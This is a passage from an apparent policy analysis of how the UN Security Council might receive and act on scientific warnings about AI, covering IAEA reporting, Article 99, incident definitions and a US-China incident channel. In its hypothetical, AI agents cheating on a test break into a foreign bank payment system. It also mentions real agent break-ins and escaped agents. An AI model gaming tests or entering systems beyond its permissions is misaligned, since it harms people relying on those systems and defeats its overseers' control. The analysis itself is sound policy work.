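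The largest recorded shift in any state's position was the American one between 2024 and 2025, and it went against the scientists. Assessments may have influenced Russia's position. In 2023 Polyanskiy wanted specialists to study the risks before the Council treated AI as a threat. By 2026 two international bodies had studied them, and Russia's speaker that year put human control first among the ways of reducing them. He may have accepted the hazard because of the assessments or the summer's accidents, or he may have been repeating a phrase that every government can support. Russia now objected instead that each state should decide its own controls.

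## What an AI assessment would need to support Council action

Russia's wish that each state decide its own controls on AI is a political position, and scientists cannot remove it. But a Council that did want to act on a warning about AI would also meet practical obstacles. In September 2026 New York University's Center on International Cooperation listed five gaps in *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, the paper subtitled *Aware but Unwired*:

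- the Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI risks;
- its members do not consistently consider AI when they deal with particular countries;
- its existing mechanisms struggle to attribute responsibility when AI causes harm;
- the implications of AI for finding a threat to the peace under Article 39 remain underdeveloped;
- the Council lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation and sanctions monitoring.

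The Center doubts that the permanent members would agree on a new subsidiary body or agenda item, so it proposes adapting the tools the Council already has. A scientific assessment could help with everything on the list except the Council's own use of AI. It would need a way to reach Council members, an agreed threshold for raising the alarm, and evidence about conflict as well as AI.

### The atomic agency's route, and Article 99

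The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has a route to the Security Council that the AI bodies lack. Under Article XII of its statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board calls on the government concerned to correct the non-compliance and must report it to the Security Council and the General Assembly.

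Politics affects both the Board's vote and the Council's response. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 but did not vote to report it to the Council until February 2006, when the vote was 27 to three with five abstentions. The Council imposed sanctions that December. In June 2011 the Board reported Syria over a building, destroyed in an Israeli air strike, that the agency thought was very likely a secret reactor. Russia and China voted against the report, and the Council took no action on it.

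Adding the same clause to the UN AI Panel's terms would achieve little. IAEA inspectors compare what a government has declared with what they find, so they can report that a state has broken a particular promise. The Panel, which reports to the Global Dialogue and the General Assembly, has no inspectors, and states have made no promises about AI that it could check. At the Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, Secretary-General Guterres backed calls for a UN agency, possibly modelled on the IAEA. The permanent members' reaction was muted, according to the Organization for World Peace's *Secretary General Proposes New UN Agency To Mitigate AI Risks*.

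Article 99 of the Charter offers a shorter path, because the Council's rules of procedure require its president to call a meeting if the Secretary-General brings a matter to the Council under that article. Guterres could attach a Panel brief to his letter and argue in his own name that the danger threatens peace, so the scientists would not have to make a claim outside their competence. But the article guarantees only a meeting. Guterres invoked it over Gaza on 6 December 2023, and two days later the United States vetoed the draft resolution that followed.

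Secretaries-General have kept Article 99 for particular crises. Days before the 2026 General Assembly, Guterres named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequalities, according to the Center on International Cooperation. There is no report that he used the article. It would probably have been poorly suited to a general warning, since members could have replied that they were already discussing AI. An incident that set two governments against each other would suit it better. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to use it.

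Members can also have the Council invite the Panel, because it may invite anyone it considers competent to supply information. If the Panel gave the regular briefings on AI that Slovenia proposed in 2025, the monthly president would have less room to pick a reassuring or an alarming scientist. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (March 2026) urged fuller use of existing working methods to raise incidents when formal discussion proves difficult. Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States did this in March 2020, when they raised cyberattacks on Georgia under "any other business" in closed consultations. A member could raise a Panel brief in the same way, without a new mandate or the risk of a veto.

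### One incident, two kinds of question

It is harder to say when to use these routes. The WHO's process for declaring an emergency starts with four questions that a government must answer about an outbreak, and we can adapt them to a hypothetical AI incident.

Suppose a company in country A is testing AI agents, and some of them, looking for a way to cheat on the test, get into the system that settles payments between banks in country B. For two days, cards fail and wages go unpaid, including the army's. The two countries dispute a stretch of border, and both keep troops there. B's investigators trace the traffic to A within hours. On the third day, the company realises that its agents were responsible.

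| Question, adapted from the WHO's | Answer | What the answer rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Is the harm serious? | Yes | Failed payments, which B's central bank can count |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Probably | Comparison with earlier incidents, most of which companies chose to disclose |
| Is there a significant risk to other countries? | Unknown | Where else the same model is running and which other banks use the same software |
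| Is there a significant risk that other countries will cut off services or connections? | Probably | A forecast of what governments will do |

The WHO's scheme requires notification after at least two positive answers, so this incident would qualify on the first day. One flaw in the adapted test is that its second question would catch fewer incidents as they became common. After the break-ins of 2026, another by AI agents would be less unexpected but no less dangerous. The WHO partly avoids this problem with a short list of diseases that governments must always report. An AI scheme could similarly list events that always count, such as agents entering another country's critical systems without permission.

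The other flaw concerns who must report. In an epidemic, the government where the disease appears usually knows most about it. In this case, B's government sees the harm, but A's company holds the records that explain it, and A's government may know nothing. Both governments would have to report, and A would need a law requiring the company to inform A's officials.

Members would then turn to Article 39 and ask whether there is a threat to the peace, which none of the answers in the table settles. They would want to know whether A's government ordered the attack. According to Security Council Report, linking an operation to a particular network may not reveal who directed it, and holding a state responsible takes evidence that it controlled, funded or supported the operation, or at least knew of it and tolerated it. States have agreed not to knowingly allow their territory to be used for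 such wrongful acts. A's government could truthfully plead ignorance for the first two days, but not afterwards if the company told it on the third day and it did nothing. Members would also have to guess whether B believed A and what B's commanders would do on the border in the meantime, because engineers cannot answer either question.

If A and B were allies with no disputed border, every technical answer in the table would stay the same, but hardly any member would call the incident a threat to the peace. Australia's discovery that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health database was a milder case of this kind. A scientific panel would send the Council the same report whether or not A and B were allies, so whether members saw a threat or an accident would depend entirely on their judgment of the two governments.

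Article 34 would fit the invented incident better. It lets the Council investigate a situation that might lead to "international friction". To do so, members need to know only that harm crossed a border and that the two governments disagree about its cause. Their most useful request would be for A to make the company hand over its agents' records, which would also help with attribution because they could show whether anyone had ordered the agents to attack.

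### Defining and reporting an incident

A reporting system needs a definition of an AI incident that governments share. In 2024 the OECD proposed one that separates incidents, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction causes harm, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. A year later it proposed a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" in similar terms, but a disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible. The two-day payments failure might not qualify, since the system recovered.

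Such definitions work for regulators because they mostly act after harm has occurred. A government that wants to prevent a clash needs to hear earlier, including about cases the OECD would class as hazards, in which an agent escaped but was caught before doing damage. That means many more reports, most of them about events that cause no harm. Diplomats would soon stop reading if they received them all, so a workable scheme would probably send hazards to technical staff and only cross-border incidents to foreign ministries. Since 2024 the UN has had a directory of officials whom governments can contact about cyber incidents, and these officials could receive such alerts.

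The United States and China have gone furthest towards setting up their own channel. Security experts from the two countries hold a dialogue that helps to inform official talks. In September 2026 they urged both governments to prepare for a particularly dangerous case, in which an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation and leave Washington or Beijing minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Their proposals included human control over consequential cyberattacks and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

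On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). By the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit five days later, the two governments had agreed on a looser arrangement. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term), and the Chinese State Council announced one for "AI incidents" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave the same account. None of these texts defines an incident or repeats Bessent's reference to national security. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026),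 which may matter more in a fast-moving emergency.

Little is known to have followed. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Bessent still spoke of the channel as a plan on 10 November. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel, which incidents would be reportable or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument that without shared criteria the two countries could still mistake a technical event for an attack.

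Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but moments later spoke only of "major military actions", a much smaller commitment. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not mention the incident channel. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

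Advocates of such a channel often cite the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987 and which still pass arms control notifications between Washington and Moscow around the clock. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that a government announcing a missile launch is describing its own act, whereas companies hold the information about AI. Some of the recent break-ins came to light only because companies reported themselves. Al-Sayed concludes that the model is pointless unless governments also regulate the companies.

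"Pointless" is probably too strong. In the payments example, A's officials could have used a hotline on the first day to tell B that they had not ordered an attack and were looking for its source. B could not have checked this, but it might have waited. By the third day A would have had evidence to show B, if the company had told A what it knew. Neither government has announced any link between the channel and the UN, and countries such as Australia, whose systems an agent has already entered, are not part of it. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thought it could set a precedent for other countries.

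### Who could show that AI endangers peace

Even a perfect system for reporting accidents would not show the Council how accidents lead to war. The Panel cannot do much of this work, because the Assembly barred it from military subjects. Research on this question is also at an early stage. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that present AI systems could help start a nuclear war by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information in a crisis. This account is plausible and does not depend on loss of control, but it relies on psychology because there has been no such war to study.

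Near misses and simulations offer some evidence. On 9 November 1979, computers at the US air defence command displayed a large Soviet missile attack because test data had entered the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found nothing and stood down within minutes. The episode shows that a technical fault can look like an attack, and that people can catch the mistake if they have independent instruments and a few minutes to use them. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) reports simulations in which five language models played the leaders of rival nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Those models are now long out of date, and a program's choices in a game are weak evidence of how ministers advised by such a program would act.

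Several bodies could collect better evidence. The AI Safety Report may cover military subjects, but it has no Russian or American government nominee to advise it. Governments also have a forum on autonomous weapons in Geneva, which met for ten days in 2025 to work through a draft text on definitions, prohibitions and accountability, according to SIPRI. Its delegates negotiate rules and do not investigate events. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research is closer to what the Council needs, since it is a research body inside the UN that may study weapons. Security Council Report cites its work on attributing cyber incidents.

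The Council also appoints small panels of experts to monitor its sanctions, and they report to it directly. In 2021 the panel on Libya reported that armed drones able to attack without a link to an operator had hunted down retreating fighters in 2020. The panel did not state whether the drones had killed anyone while operating on their own, and many headlines overstated the finding. But the finding came from ordinary work on one country, and nobody had to agree on a general theory of AI first. The Center on International Cooperation recommends making more use of such experts and including AI in the analysis of each country, which is how climate entered the Council's texts after 2017. However, a permanent member can block a panel's renewal. Russia did this in March 2024 to the panel on North Korea, which then closed.

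### Should scientists want this role?

Some governments think the Council should leave AI to others. The General Assembly has 193 members and the Council has fifteen. Two of the five states with a veto are home to the companies that make almost all the leading models, and either could block a text about an accident at one of its own firms. According to the Stimson Center, Russia argued in 2025 that Council work would duplicate the talks on autonomous weapons and the Assembly's new Global Mechanism on cyber issues. Even the four-member statement of late 2025 only urged others to "anticipate, assess and address emerging risks". Pytlak reads this as a sign of how divided states are over whether the Council should have any part in governing AI.

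The Assembly is the better place to write general rules. The Council's defenders can accept this and reply that the Charter requires the Council to be able to function continuously, so it can meet within hours of an incident, and that only the Council can bind a government that refuses to cooperate. Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, also observes that speakers in the Council's 2025 debate discussed military AI, while the Assembly's meeting on AI governance the next day left it out. But the Assembly has since created separate processes on AI in the military domain, so the defenders' case is only partly convincing, and it is stronger for emergencies than for policy.

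A more serious worry is that the role would damage the science. If a finding could lead to sanctions, governments would fight harder over who sits on a panel and how it words its conclusions, and companies would have more reason to withhold data. For example, within days of the IAEA Board's vote in February 2006 to report Iran to the Security Council, Iran stopped applying the agreement that had given inspectors wider access, so the agency knew less about the nuclear programme than it had before the vote. The UN AI Panel is more vulnerable to such losses because it depends on what companies choose to publish.

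The danger would be smaller if the Panel only published its hazard findings for everyone. The Secretary-General or a member state could then decide whether to take one to the Council, and would answer for the claim that the hazard threatens peace. This would not protect the Panel completely, because governments would soon learn which findings the Secretary-General was likely to use. Avoiding the Council would not protect it either, since the United States voted against the Panel when the Panel had no role there.

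The remaining objection, that AI belongs to national regulators, is sound for preventing accidents, because a regulator can inspect a laboratory, order a company to stop a test and fine it, and the Council cannot. But in the payments example, B's regulator has no authority over a company in A, and A's regulator may have no duty towards B. The United States and China accepted this limit of national regulation when they agreed that each should be able to warn the other.

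The Council has a precedent in resolution 1540 of 2004, which required all states to pass and enforce laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from armed groups but let each state draft its own. A similar resolution on AI could require governments to make their companies report cross-border incidents, and to share the reports with any country affected. Critics complained in 2004 that fifteen states were legislating for the rest, and they would complain again. The resolution would also need the consent of the United States and China, whose companies it would mostly bind.
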